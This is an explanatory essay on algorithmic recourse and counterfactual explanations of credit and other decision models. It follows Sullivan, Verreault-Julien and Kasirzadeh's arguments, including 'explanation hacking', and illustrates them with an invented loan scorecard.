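# Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh on explanation hacking and algorithmic recourse

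## Counterfactual explanations, recourse and the case for putting recourse first

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that relies on such a model to turn down a 28-year-old software engineer's mortgage application. She wants to know why the bank refused her and what she can do to get the loan in future. The second question is about algorithmic recourse, a person's ability to reverse a model's decision by changing things within their power. The survey covers more than fifty papers from the technical literature on recourse.

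Good advice on how to get a different decision can be a poor explanation of the original one. Emily Sullivan moved from the Netherlands to the University of Edinburgh in 2025 and is a senior lecturer in philosophy there, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's profile *Emily Sullivan*. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who was also previously at Edinburgh, is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in both philosophy and software and societal systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Atoosa Kasirzadeh*. In 2022, Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien argued that recourse is a recommendation, not an explanation. *Explanation Hacking* (2024), which Sullivan wrote with Kasirzadeh, argues that putting recourse first lets whoever gives the explanation choose, from many true ones, the one that suits them.

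### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have reversed a model's decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions to the people they affect. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it on £45,000. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to explain or disclose the model's inner workings. A modern model can contain millions of interacting variables, which nobody knows how to convey to a layperson, and its owner usually wants to keep it secret.

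To compute one, a programmer holds the trained model f fixed. Let x be the applicant's data, y′ the outcome the applicant wanted, and x′ an altered version of the data. The programmer looks for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is zero when the altered applicant gets the wanted outcome, and it grows as the model's output moves away from that outcome. The term d is the distance between the real applicant and the altered one. The weight λ sets how heavily the squared term counts. In practice, the programmer solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the wanted outcome. The result is roughly the smallest change that flips the decision.

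Everything then depends on what "smallest" means, since a year of age and a thousand dollars share no unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features k. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people in the data typically lie from the median on feature k, so a change counts for less when the feature varies a lot from person to person. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

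Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For one Black student with an exam score of 28, the output was that the predicted grade would have been average if the student had both scored 33.5 and been white. The method can therefore show that a prediction depends on race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the things the decision depended on.

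Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand why they got a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result next time. The third aim is recourse. The formula doesn't guarantee it, because the smallest change that flips the decision may well be a change of age, which the person can't make.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, deal with this by restricting the search:

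minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here a is an action, meaning a list of changes to the applicant's data, and +1 stands for approval. A(x) is the set of actions open to someone with data x. It excludes changes to age or marital status, and it allows a person to gain a PhD but not to lose one. The method finds the allowed action that leads to approval at the lowest cost, using a measure of cost chosen by the programmer. If no allowed action leads to approval, the method proves that the model gives this person no recourse, which the unrestricted search can't do. Otherwise, it produces a list of actions that do, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. Their hypothetical applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

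A recourse explanation (Sullivan prefers "recourse recommendation") is a counterfactual explanation limited to feasible, actionable changes. Ustun and colleagues write that such changes do not reflect the principal reasons for a prediction, and that their tools are not meant to reveal how the model works.

### An illustrative scorecard

An invented scorecard shows how far apart the two kinds of answer can be. No real lender uses it. Money is in thousands of dollars, nobody under 55 loses points for age, and the lender approves at 57:

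Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2 × (years over 55)

The applicant is 65, earns 50 and owes 70. Her score is 50 + 25 − 14 − 20 = 41, which is 16 points short.

| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years younger | 50 + 25 − 14 − 4 = 57 | Approved |
| 50 less debt and 20 more income | 50 + 35 − 4 − 20 = 61 | Approved |
| 32 more income | 50 + 41 − 14 − 20 = 57 | Approved |
| No debt at all | 50 + 25 − 0 − 20 = 55 | Refused |

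The first two rows mirror a pair of explanations in *Explanation Hacking*, "Retirement" and "Debt". Both are true counterfactual explanations of the same refusal. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 years for age, 20 for debt and 15 for income. An eight-year change in age is then a distance of 0.8, while the changes in debt and income add up to 2.5 + 1.3 = 3.8, so the formula of Wachter and colleagues selects age. The restricted search of Ustun and colleagues can't select age, because people can't get younger, so it can change only income and debt. It wouldn't necessarily produce the second row, which overshoots by 4 points, because with 20 more income, paying off 30 of the debt would be enough.

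### Principal reasons

US credit law required lenders to explain refusals well before computer scientists took up counterfactuals. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compare the two approaches. The law never defines a principal reason exactly, but the official commentary on the rules suggests two ways to find one. For each factor, the lender can measure how far the applicant's points fall below the average, either among people who only just passed or among all applicants. The factors with the biggest shortfalls are the principal reasons, but neither method shows what changes would get the applicant approved.

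If the average applicant on the invented scorecard earns 60, owes 20 and is under 55, the 65-year-old scores 5 points lower than that applicant on income, 10 lower on debt and 20 lower on age. Age is therefore the principal reason for her refusal, but it is the only one of the three factors that a recourse explanation will never include.

Barocas and colleagues trace the difference to two ideas of what respecting someone's autonomy means. On one, the applicant deserves to know which factors dominated the decision, whether or not she can change them. On the other, she needs to know how her choices affect the outcome, so that she can act in her own interest. Recourse therefore favours the features that are easiest to change, whereas a principal reason may be hard or impossible to change. Barocas and colleagues worry that helpful advice could conceal a decision based largely on race, and could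 leave people believing that they had controlled the outcome. The 65-year-old who hears only about her debt is given no reason to ask whether the lender is treating older people fairly.

The legal notices can still be unclear. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short or by how much, while a counterfactual gives both. The legislative history that Barocas and colleagues quote also describes the notices as educational, a way for rejected applicants to learn where their credit standing is deficient. Advice about debt and income could serve that purpose rather well.

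### The case for recourse first

Recourse-first is the view that recourse explanations are ethically preferable to other explanations. The label comes from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, who reject the view, so it is worth looking at what its supposed defenders wrote. The fullest philosophical defence of recourse is *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020), by the computer scientist Venkatasubramanian and the philosopher Alfano.

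Venkatasubramanian and Alfano start from the fact that people make long plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender refuses the loan, the refusal disrupts every later step. The applicant can plan around it only if she knows what would change the decision, because people can plan for a goal only once there is a means to reach it. The stakes are high for people with few resources to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with a suspended driving licence reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those said they could not find another.

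Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that many of the things people value are "modally robust", meaning that they deliver a benefit across a range of circumstances, including ones that never come about. A friend, for example, favours you now and would still favour you if things went badly. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse has the same structure. Getting one refusal reversed is a single benefit, but a person who *enjoys* recourse could get a harmful decision reversed if one came along, and knows this. This knowledge allows them to trust the system and start on something risky. Pettit's framework judges goods by their consequences, so Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add an argument for readers who prefer Kant. If human dignity rests on the capacity to set goals and direct one's own life, then recourse protects the conditions for dignity.

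They also reply to the complaint that recourse distracts from the poverty that makes refusals so damaging. They point out that recourse already exists and that the well-off have most of it. A rich person can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket dismissed, and a well-connected one can call in a favour to get a job. Giving every refused applicant a way to reverse the decision would spread an existing good more evenly. To make recourse dependable, they want lenders to honour the advice they give even if the model changes, at least until a stated expiry date, and to warn applicants when even the easiest route is probably too burdensome.

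A simpler argument for recourse-first, listed in *Explanation Hacking*, is that it fits users' preferences. A loan applicant who needs a car by next month may care much more about how to get approved than about how the scorecard works. Barocas and colleagues likewise imagine someone who sees the complete model, finds it overwhelming, and would rather have the counterfactual, even if that means giving the lender more personal information so that it can tailor the advice.

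These arguments make a strong case that recourse matters, but Venkatasubramanian and Alfano don't claim that it matters more than understanding. They call recourse "a fundamental good" and say that we must place a high value on it. They observe that an explanation can give insight into a decision without providing recourse, and they concentrate on recourse because of its link to trust and planning. A later summary of the paper, Alfano (2023), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, comes closest to ranking the two. Alfano writes there that people need to understand why they got a verdict and, "perhaps even more so", what it would take to reverse it, but this is a hedged remark made in passing, and he gives no argument for it.

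Their notion of recourse is also broader than the one in Ustun and colleagues' formula, because it includes appeals against decisions based on faulty data. Alfano opens with such a case, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which automated the detection of welfare fraud from 2016 and produced nearly half a million false accusations. The victims needed someone to correct the record and had no need to change their behaviour. Alfano notes that many of them lacked the legal and technical knowledge to show how the algorithm had gone wrong. The case strongly illustrates why people need a way to reverse decisions, but it supports giving them understanding at least as much as giving them a list of things to change, because these people struggled to get a reversal largely because they couldn't explain the error.

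Karimi and colleagues go further and include understanding in the definition of recourse. On their account, a person has recourse if she can understand an unfavourable decision and accordingly act to change her situation, so a bank that offers recourse must answer both of the software engineer's questions. Taken at face value, this means recourse can't be ranked above understanding, because it includes understanding. But in their survey they then replace her first question, "Why was I refused?", with the question of what profile would have got her the loan, and her second with the question of what actions would have given her that profile. For the 65-year-old with the debts, a profile eight years younger answers the new first question, but so does one with less debt and more income, and the definition gives no reason to choose one over the other.

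## Sullivan and Verreault-Julien: recourse as a recommendation

In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) assume that recourse is desirable and ask how to design it well. They don't argue that it is the best response to opaque models, and they add that offering it doesn't exempt a lender from other ethical standards. They propose that designers stop treating recourse as a kind of explanation and judge it by what people are really free to do.

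### Explanation without recourse, recourse without explanation

Someone can have an explanation but no recourse, as when an applicant learns only that she would have got the loan if she were younger. Race raises the same problem. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien cite tests on a simplified model built from the data of COMPAS, software that US courts use to predict reoffending. In those tests, a different race was often among the changes that would reverse a risk rating. A person can change some other features only indirectly, for example by repaying debt to raise her credit score.

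Few people in the field would dispute this, since Ustun and colleagues restricted their search for the same reason. But recourse could still be just the actionable kind of explanation, so the argument depends mostly on the converse claim that someone can have recourse without an explanation. If the decisive factor was one the applicant can't change, advice about her debt hides it. She then doesn't know what Sullivan and Verreault-Julien call the "central difference-makers" of the decision, and doesn't really understand it. The advice can also mask bias, as Barocas and colleagues feared, because people who audit models for fairness often look for misuse of the features that recourse leaves out.

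This argument proves slightly less than it seems to. "With 50 less debt and 20 more income, you would have got the loan" is true of the invented scorecard, and one could call it a partial explanation. Denying that it explains anything requires a standard on which an explanation must include the most important factors, and Sullivan and Verreault-Julien don't defend one at length. But their proposal can rest on a weaker claim they also make, that even when a counterfactual both explains a decision and helps someone reverse it, its explanatory value isn't what makes it helpful. Good advice may reveal little about the model, so designers need a separate test for it.

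Treating recourse as a recommendation changes how developers should evaluate it. They have measured how well users understand the model's boundary between approval and refusal, when they should have asked whether users could act on the advice. Designers can also choose the advice separately from how they present it, and the presentation might work better without counterfactuals. They can also borrow from research on recommendation systems, which pick a few films or news stories for each user from a huge catalogue. Just as a good film recommendation suits the viewer, the best advice suits the applicant, and it may be very different from the smallest change that flips the decision.

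### The capability approach

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien use the capability approach, first developed by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, to explain what makes advice suit someone. It measures how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as cycling or being healthy. A *capability* is a real, not merely formal, freedom to achieve a functioning. Someone who could cycle to work but takes the bus has the capability without the functioning.

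People need resources such as money, qualifications and social connections to have capabilities. But the same resources don't give everyone the same capabilities, because personal, social and environmental conditions, called conversion factors, affect how well someone turns resources into capabilities. A person with depression, for example, may need more resources than someone else to reach the same level of motivation. Discrimination and climate can have similar effects.

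On this account, getting a favourable decision from a model is a functioning, and recourse is the capability to get one. A recommendation is good only if the person has the real freedom to carry it out. Without that freedom, she has no recourse, even if the recommended change is possible in theory.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien argue against simply giving people the advice they prefer. One reason is that people can't always act on their preferences. For example, someone born in Canada may want to become president of the United States. This does little to separate a preference-based approach from their capability approach, because a system built around preferences could also stick to feasible options. Their other reasons are better. Advice can change what people want, as when an applicant learns how hard it would be to get the loan and loses interest, so the preferences the system is trying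 to satisfy may shift. A designer also learns little about social constraints from people's preferences. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien imagine a woman who rules out more education because her community would frown on it. A system that only tracked her preferences would learn to stop suggesting education, whereas the capability approach prompts the designer to ask how free she was to choose it.

The approach also favours offering several distinct recommendations. A designer rarely knows what a particular applicant can do, so a varied list is more likely to include something she can do. Having more good options also gives her more freedom, whichever one she takes. Yet only 16 of the 60 algorithms in the survey by Karimi and colleagues included diversity as a constraint. Most work on diversity measures it by the distance between counterfactuals, often after a first search has produced the candidates.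 If those candidates are similar, picking the most varied among them won't make the list diverse.

Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also suggest varying the list by the time and resources a change would take. Time matters because a degree takes years and some options open up only once a person's children are older. Resources matter because the usual cost measures assume that everyone has the same conversion factors. They also warn of option overload, where too many suggestions make it harder to act on any of them, so an extra one can shrink a person's capabilities. The best number might be two for one user and five for another, and they leave this to user studies.

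### Two applicants with the same data

The scorecard example shows what these ideas add. The 65-year-old, who earns 50 and owes 70, needs a score of 57. If income and debt change in steps of 10 and her age stays fixed, four minimal combinations of changes would get her the loan. The last column gives each combination's distance, calculated with Wachter and colleagues' formula and the same typical spreads as before.

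| Change in income | Change in debt | Score at 65 | Score at 66 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −60 | 58 | 56 | 3.7 |
| +20 | −30 | 57 | 55 | 2.8 |
| +30 | −10 | 58 | 56 | 2.5 |
| +40 | none | 61 | 59 | 2.7 |

Suppose two women fit this description. One works full-time and has 60 in savings, which don't count on the scorecard. The other works part-time, cares for her husband and has no savings. A method that offers only the closest of the four options would tell both to earn 30 more and pay off 10.

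That is poor advice for the woman with savings. Her easiest option is the first row, even though it has the greatest distance, because she can pay off 60 in an afternoon and look for another 10 of income, perhaps through overtime. A varied list would help her a lot. A designer using both proposed measures might show her the first and last rows, which differ most in the time and money they take, and leave out the middle two to keep the list short.

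All four may be closed to the carer. She can't pay off 60, and earning 40 more would mean nearly doubling her pay, which she could do only if someone else looked after her husband. Affordable home care is a conversion factor, and no entry on the scorecard reflects it. If she managed to pay off 10 a year, she would gain 2 points, but she loses 2 each birthday, so she would get no closer to approval. By the method of Ustun and colleagues, she would have recourse, because the changes are allowed and lead to approval. By the standard of Sullivan and Verreault-Julien she has none, and a longer list made from the same two features wouldn't give her any.

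Time matters for the other woman too. Once she turns 66, only the last row still leads to approval. She couldn't tell this from advice about income and debt alone, so she might do as the lender suggested but apply after her birthday, and have no idea why it refused her again.

### Is gaming a problem for the user?

Some ways to raise a score don't improve the outcome it is meant to predict. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts, which may improve a credit score without making anyone more likely to repay. Researchers call this gaming, and many treat it as a defect in recourse. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien don't see why it should be a problem for users. They argue that if a trick gets people something they value, it promotes their capabilities, and write, "This may seem like a bug, but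 it is a feature." They accept that there may be reasons to prevent gaming, but think these have nothing to do with the user's well-being.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that gaming can hurt the user as well. They distinguish acceptance, which reverses the model's decision, from improvement, which changes the fact that the model tries to predict. In their example, a hospital uses a model to admit visitors who are unlikely to have Covid. Cough drops may suppress a visitor's symptoms and so get her in, but she is just as likely to be infected, whereas vaccination lowers the risk itself. They therefore replace the requirement that the model approve the changed applicant with a requirement that she probably improve:

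minimise cost(a; x), subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

Y = 1 means that the good outcome really holds (for example, no infection or a repaid loan), and γ is the confidence level the user asks for. Solving this requires causal knowledge, at least a graph of which features affect which others and the outcome, with no hidden common causes.

Gaming advice may also work against the user's interest, because models change. A hospital or lender that promises to honour such advice commits itself to wrong decisions, but without that promise people may put effort into a trick that stops working when the model is updated. König and colleagues argue that a real improvement will still count under an accurate model. This is a good reason to avoid slow or expensive tricks, but a weak reason to avoid the cough drops, which work at the door today. König and colleagues also concede in a note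 that gaming may be justified when a model performs a morally questionable task. A trick that won back the 20 points the scorecard takes off for age might qualify.

The capability approach itself supplies a stronger objection. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien say that designers should consider both which recommendations people can carry out and which would most improve their lives, and they suggest favouring changes to income, education and health. By that test, paying off debt is a better recommendation than opening dummy accounts, even if both lead to approval. Someone who games an accurate lending model also gets a loan she may well be unable to repay. So at least some of the reasons against gaming concern the user's well-being.

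Gaming by some users can also leave others worse off. Chen, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2025), in *To Give or Not to Give?*, model a lender that can give or withhold advice. Refused applicants can follow the advice and become better borrowers, or they can lie by copying the profile of someone the lender would approve, perhaps one found on an online forum. The lender gains 1 for each loan repaid and loses 1 for each default. Profiles from recourse advice are especially useful to copy because they are close to the line between refusal and approval. A self-interested lender will therefore often withhold advice from many people, and sometimes from most.

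Chen and colleagues simulated this with data on law students, incomes and German borrowers. As the lender advised more people, a smaller share of the refused applicants generally followed the advice and a larger share copied a profile. Withholding advice made approval harder to get, often most of all for disadvantaged groups. Subsidies for the recommended changes led more people to improve honestly. Generous subsidies also narrowed the gaps between groups, but smaller ones could widen them by helping only people whose costs were already low. The gaming here is lying, which is worse than anything Sullivan and Verreault-Julien explicitly defend, and the behaviour is simulated. Still, it shows how gaming that benefits one applicant can lead to later applicants being denied advice.

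Avasarala and colleagues study what happens when a lender keeps retraining its model on people who have followed its advice. The lender scores applicants with a list of weights w, one for each feature, and recommends the action

a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G w

C contains the costs of changing each feature, κ sets how strongly people respond, and G describes how a change in one feature affects others, for example when education raises income, which raises savings. The formula doesn't include the action's effect on repayment. People do whatever raises their score at the lowest cost, and only the lender's choice of weights can steer them towards becoming better borrowers.

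They look for weights that stay the same when the lender retrains. On partly synthetic loan data and the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, these weights gave lower prediction errors than a lender that ignored people's responses, and the advantage grew as the responses got stronger. This is decent evidence that a lender should anticipate the effects of its advice. The evidence about gaming is weaker, because the comparison measures prediction error, not gaming, and the method assumes that the lender already knows the causal graph.

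### When everyone follows the advice

Applicants who genuinely improve can also be rejected if places are limited. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, describe an applicant whose credit score is 50 points too low. Raising it might take her six months to a year, and by then the required score may have risen because other applicants have improved or stronger ones have arrived.

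They simulated 100 applicants competing for 10 places in each of 50 rounds, with 8 to 12 newcomers per round. They measured reliability as the share of people who succeeded among those who reached the score they had been told to reach. When each applicant either followed the advice exactly or did nothing, reliability always tended to fall over time. It was close to zero once about half of them followed the advice and there were at least 9 newcomers per round.

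Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, finds the same problem in data on real people's incomes and credit. By default, the model accepts the top 40% of applicants and resets the bar after people have changed. People who followed advice aimed at the original bar put in effort but ended up hardly better off than if nobody had acted. Jabbari therefore sets higher targets and, in one version, chooses whom to advise. This works better, but it requires more effort from the people who follow the advice, and it can be unequal. In one test on income data, the method advised about 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and it raised the success rate by about 23 percentage points for refused men and about 11 for refused women.

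This is a difficulty for the capability approach. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien are wary of systems that hold back recommendations, even very demanding ones, because people may believe they have fewer options than they do. But when the number of loans or places is fixed, not everyone can have the real freedom to get one, and a lender or university that gives everyone a long list of recommendations may mislead most of them. The problem is less serious for a lender like the one with the scorecard, which approves anyone who scores at least 57.

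### Can anyone measure capabilities?

A designer who wants to recommend only what people can really do needs a way to find out what they can do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien reply that existing methods already rely on stand-ins for this, such as a short distance or a small number of changes, and that the capability approach can help designers choose better ones. They point to the United Nations' Human Development Index, which uses income, education and life expectancy to compare how people fare across countries. People who do well on these measures are probably more able to carry out a recommendation. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also cite research on older people's use of public transport, where housing density and physical fitness are more relevant.

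These measures work best for comparing groups. To distinguish the carer from the woman with savings, a lender would have to know about the husband's health and the price of home care, and many applicants would have good reason not to share such details. Causal models may not solve this either, since they may not always be able to represent social norms and power relations, as Sullivan and Verreault-Julien point out. They also suggest asking users which kinds of options they want to see, which seems more practical.

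Recent technical work hasn't moved far in this direction. Fonseca and colleagues, who cite the 2022 paper, let applicants differ in how willing they are to act, but being willing to act is not the same as being free to. Jabbari gives everyone the same budget for change, but notes that individual budgets would work the same way. In the formula of Avasarala and colleagues, the costs are the same for everyone, so the carer and the woman with savings would get identical advice.

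### Saying that advice is not an explanation

Sullivan later returned to the worry that recourse misleads people. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan compares explanations of models to idealisations in science, which are deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats the particles of a gas as if they never interacted. This is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where the interactions barely affect the result. Sullivan argues that we should judge a simplified account of a model similarly, by whether its distortions suit its purpose.

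Someone who wants to understand a decision needs to know which features made the difference inside the model. The explanation can ignore how those features affect each other in the real world, especially if the model does too. Recourse, by contrast, can leave out features that mattered to the model, but it has to be right about what would happen if the person acted. That requires a causal model, and Sullivan notes that most recourse methods don't even aim for one. A single counterfactual could in principle both explain a decision and provide recourse, but she thinks this is unlikely when nobody can change the feature that mattered most.

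Sullivan concludes that recourse may legitimately omit or distort the central reasons for a decision, as long as it is presented as advice on what to do and users are clearly told that it isn't meant to help them understand the decision. She recommends user studies, which could test whether people would take in such a warning. The lender could also meet this condition fairly easily without ever mentioning the 65-year-old's age, by giving her its advice about income and debt and telling her that this isn't why it refused her.

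## Sullivan and Kasirzadeh: explanation hacking and the case for putting understanding first

If the lender tells the 65-year-old that its advice about income and debt isn't the reason it refused her, she still doesn't know the reason. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh argue that she should know it. They defend understanding-first, the view that explanations aimed at understanding the decision are ethically preferable to recourse explanations.

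They posted the preprint in March 2024. It is now chapter 10 of Durán and Pozzi's *Philosophy of Science for Machine Learning*, an open-access collection in Springer's Synthese Library. The book came out on 9 December 2025, although Springer dates it 2026.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that putting recourse first makes applicants look responsible for being refused, relies on unstated assumptions, and invites explanation hacking.

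### Who looks responsible

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh illustrate the worry about responsibility with a fire in an apartment. Suppose, to add some invented details, that the landlord never repaired faulty wiring and the tenant didn't own a fire extinguisher. Sound wiring would have prevented the fire, and the tenant could have put it out with an extinguisher. But an investigator who reports only what the tenant could have changed will mention the extinguisher but not the wiring, so the tenant will seem to be at fault.

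Recourse explanations are restricted in the same way. The 65-year-old would score 61 on the scorecard if the lender deducted nothing for age, and she needs only 57. A 50-year-old with the same income and debt would get the loan. Advising her to earn more and owe less suggests that her finances were the problem, but they were good enough for anyone aged 57 or under.

Still, advice doesn't have to imply blame. A doctor can tell a patient to exercise more without suggesting that the patient caused the illness. The objection depends on applicants taking the advice as the reason they were refused, which is more likely if the lender calls it an explanation and offers nothing else.

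### What the advice takes for granted

"With 20 more income and 30 less debt, you would have got the loan" is a statement about the scorecard, but choosing to tell the applicant this rather than something else true of the scorecard involves assumptions about her life. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh object that recourse methods hide these assumptions. The methods tend to ignore structural barriers, such as employers who won't promote a woman of 65. They treat a change as equally hard for everyone and as something a person can do immediately. They can also impose norms, because whoever decides which changes are reasonable partly decides how other people should live. Someone close to retirement may not accept that she ought to work longer hours to please a lender.

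Kasirzadeh has also written about both problems with Andrew Smart, a researcher at Google. Their *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) argues for socio-structural explanations, which cite the social structures that contribute to a model's outputs. They raised the problem of hidden choices earlier, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021). To evaluate any counterfactual, someone has to decide which facts stay fixed, and often which imagined situations are similar enough to the real one to be relevant. "Similar" is vague, and different ways of making it precise can lead to opposite verdicts on the same counterfactual. They therefore want designers to use a checklist to make their choices and value judgments explicit.

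These complaints are fair, but they apply mostly to recourse done carelessly. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien had already proposed using the capability approach to account for barriers and unequal burdens. Explaining the main reason for a decision also involves choices, such as whom to compare the applicant with. The hidden assumptions are therefore a good reason for lenders to state their assumptions, whichever kind of explanation they give, but a weaker reason to prefer understanding to recourse.

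### How explanation hacking works

Explanation hacking means searching many true counterfactual explanations for one that suits the explainer or the audience. It is possible because a single decision can have thousands of such explanations. Even the scorecard, with only three features, has hundreds. Suppose the lender considers lowering the applicant's age by 0 to 10 years, cutting her debt by 0 to 70 and raising her income by 0 to 40, the last two in steps of 10. That gives 11 × 8 × 5 = 440 combinations, and 376 of them would get the applicant approved. Changing debt and income in steps of 1 instead would give 32,021 combinations.

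Nobody can use 376 explanations, so the lender needs a filter to pick one or a few. The choice of filter largely determines which explanations the applicant gets.

| Filter | Combinations left | Lower age | Cut debt | Raise income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 376 | 354 | 339 | 324 |
| Leave age alone | 22 | 0 | 21 | 22 |
| Leave income alone | 52 | 52 | 49 | 0 |
| Leave debt alone | 37 | 36 | 0 | 34 |
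| Change only one feature | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

A filter for actionable changes keeps the 22 combinations in the second row, so its explanations never include age. Many of the 376 combinations include unnecessary changes, but even among the 22 in which every step is needed (the matching number is a coincidence), only four leave age unchanged.

The lender can also tune a filter until it gets the answer it wants. Wachter and colleagues' formula selected age because, with the typical spreads assumed earlier, each year counts as a distance of only 0.1. If the programmer raises that figure above 0.5, the closest successful combination becomes raising income by 30 and cutting debt by 10. Age disappears from the explanation, although nobody has banned it and the model hasn't changed.

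The lender can then give different audiences different explanations. It might tell the applicant that she needed 40 more income, which makes her debt seem irrelevant. It might tell a regulator worried about overborrowing that she needed 60 less debt and 10 more income, which makes debt seem the main obstacle. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry that people will receive incompatible explanations of the same decision. Both explanations here are true of the scorecard, so they conflict only if each audience takes the one it hears to be the main reason.

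Sullivan and Kasirzadeh set adversarial manipulation aside. Other researchers have shown that a model's owner can build a biased model that behaves differently when an explanation method probes it, which makes the explanation wrong. In explanation hacking, every candidate explanation is true, and the problem is which ones are selected. Explanation hacking can serve fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair, but it can also happen without bad intentions. A designer who wants to help applicants will choose the filter for actionable changes, and that filter will remove age just as a dishonest designer's would.

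### The comparison with p-hacking

The term "explanation hacking" comes from p-hacking in science, where a researcher analyses the same data in many ways, perhaps dropping some participants or trying another outcome, and reports the analysis that gives a statistically significant result. By the usual standard, a test has a 5% chance of finding an effect when there isn't one. If someone runs 20 independent tests where there is no effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The calculation behind the reported test may be correct, but readers will misinterpret the result because they don't know about the other 19 tests.

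Explanation hacking is similar in that someone tries many options, chooses one after seeing the results and reports only that one. In both cases the audience is misled about how the result was selected, and the person choosing may not realize they did anything wrong.

The analogy is weaker in two other respects. A p-hacked finding is often false, and other scientists can expose it by repeating the study with new data, whereas a hacked counterfactual is true, and anyone who reruns the model will confirm it. P-hacking also pushes the rate of false positives above the stated 5%. Explanation hacking has no equivalent error rate, and the search instead makes it unsafe for the audience to assume that the explanation they received is the most important one. If the lender says that it picked the easiest change out of hundreds, most of the deception is gone, even though the search was the same.

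Sullivan and Kasirzadeh suggest that only counterfactual explanations are open to this kind of hacking, which seems too strong. In *X Hacking*, Sharma, Redyuk and colleagues (2024) describe a similar practice with SHAP values, which divide up a prediction among the features that contributed to it. An analyst trains many models that predict about equally well, then picks one with the SHAP values she wants. In the version of the paper published in 2025, a guided search found such models about three times as fast as random sampling for features that were open to this hacking. This differs from Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's problem because the analyst changes the model, whereas the lender with the scorecard changes only the explanation. But it means a lender can't escape motivated selection just by giving up counterfactuals.

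### Finding the core reason

As a remedy, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh distinguish core dependencies from peripheral ones. A model's decision may depend on many features, but an explanation aimed at understanding should give the ones that mattered most, whether or not the applicant can change them. They call the most important factor the core reason, which corresponds to the principal reason in US credit law.

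One way to look for it, which they take from the philosopher Sam Baron, is to test for causes by intervention: change one input, hold the others fixed, and see whether the decision flips. The change can be any size, so this test can find causes that a search for the smallest change would miss. On the scorecard, age and income are both causes, because either a lower age or 32 more in income is enough for approval. Debt is not a cause by itself, since the applicant would score only 55 with no debt, but it is part of one, because having no debt and being a year younger would bring her to 57.

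This gives a fuller account of the decision than any single counterfactual, but we can't tell from it whether age or income is the core reason. To rank them, someone has to decide whether a change of eight years in age is smaller than a change of 32 in income, which brings back the problem of measuring distance.

Another chapter in the same volume raises a second difficulty. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) argues that machine-learning systems are best thought of as mathematical objects, and that explanations of them aren't causal. If so, "intervening" on the scorecard is just another calculation. This matters for the theory of explanation, but much less for the applicant, who learns the same thing about her age either way.

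Sullivan and Kasirzadeh also suggest looking for robust dependencies, meaning ones that hold across many cases. If we apply the scorecard only to 65-year-olds, age decides the outcome for everyone whose finances are good enough for a younger applicant but not good enough to make up for the 20 lost points. Among all applicants, income is more robust, since it affects every score and age affects only people over 55. The lender could therefore arrive at either age or income by choosing which applicants to consider.

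The older method from US credit law does rank the factors, and it put age first, but it also requires someone to choose a comparison group.

### Why impossible changes are allowed

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh allow explanations to cite changes that nobody can make, such as getting younger, because an explanation aimed at understanding only has to show what the decision depended on. A loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved at 57 can't make herself younger, but she can complain, warn others or take her business elsewhere.

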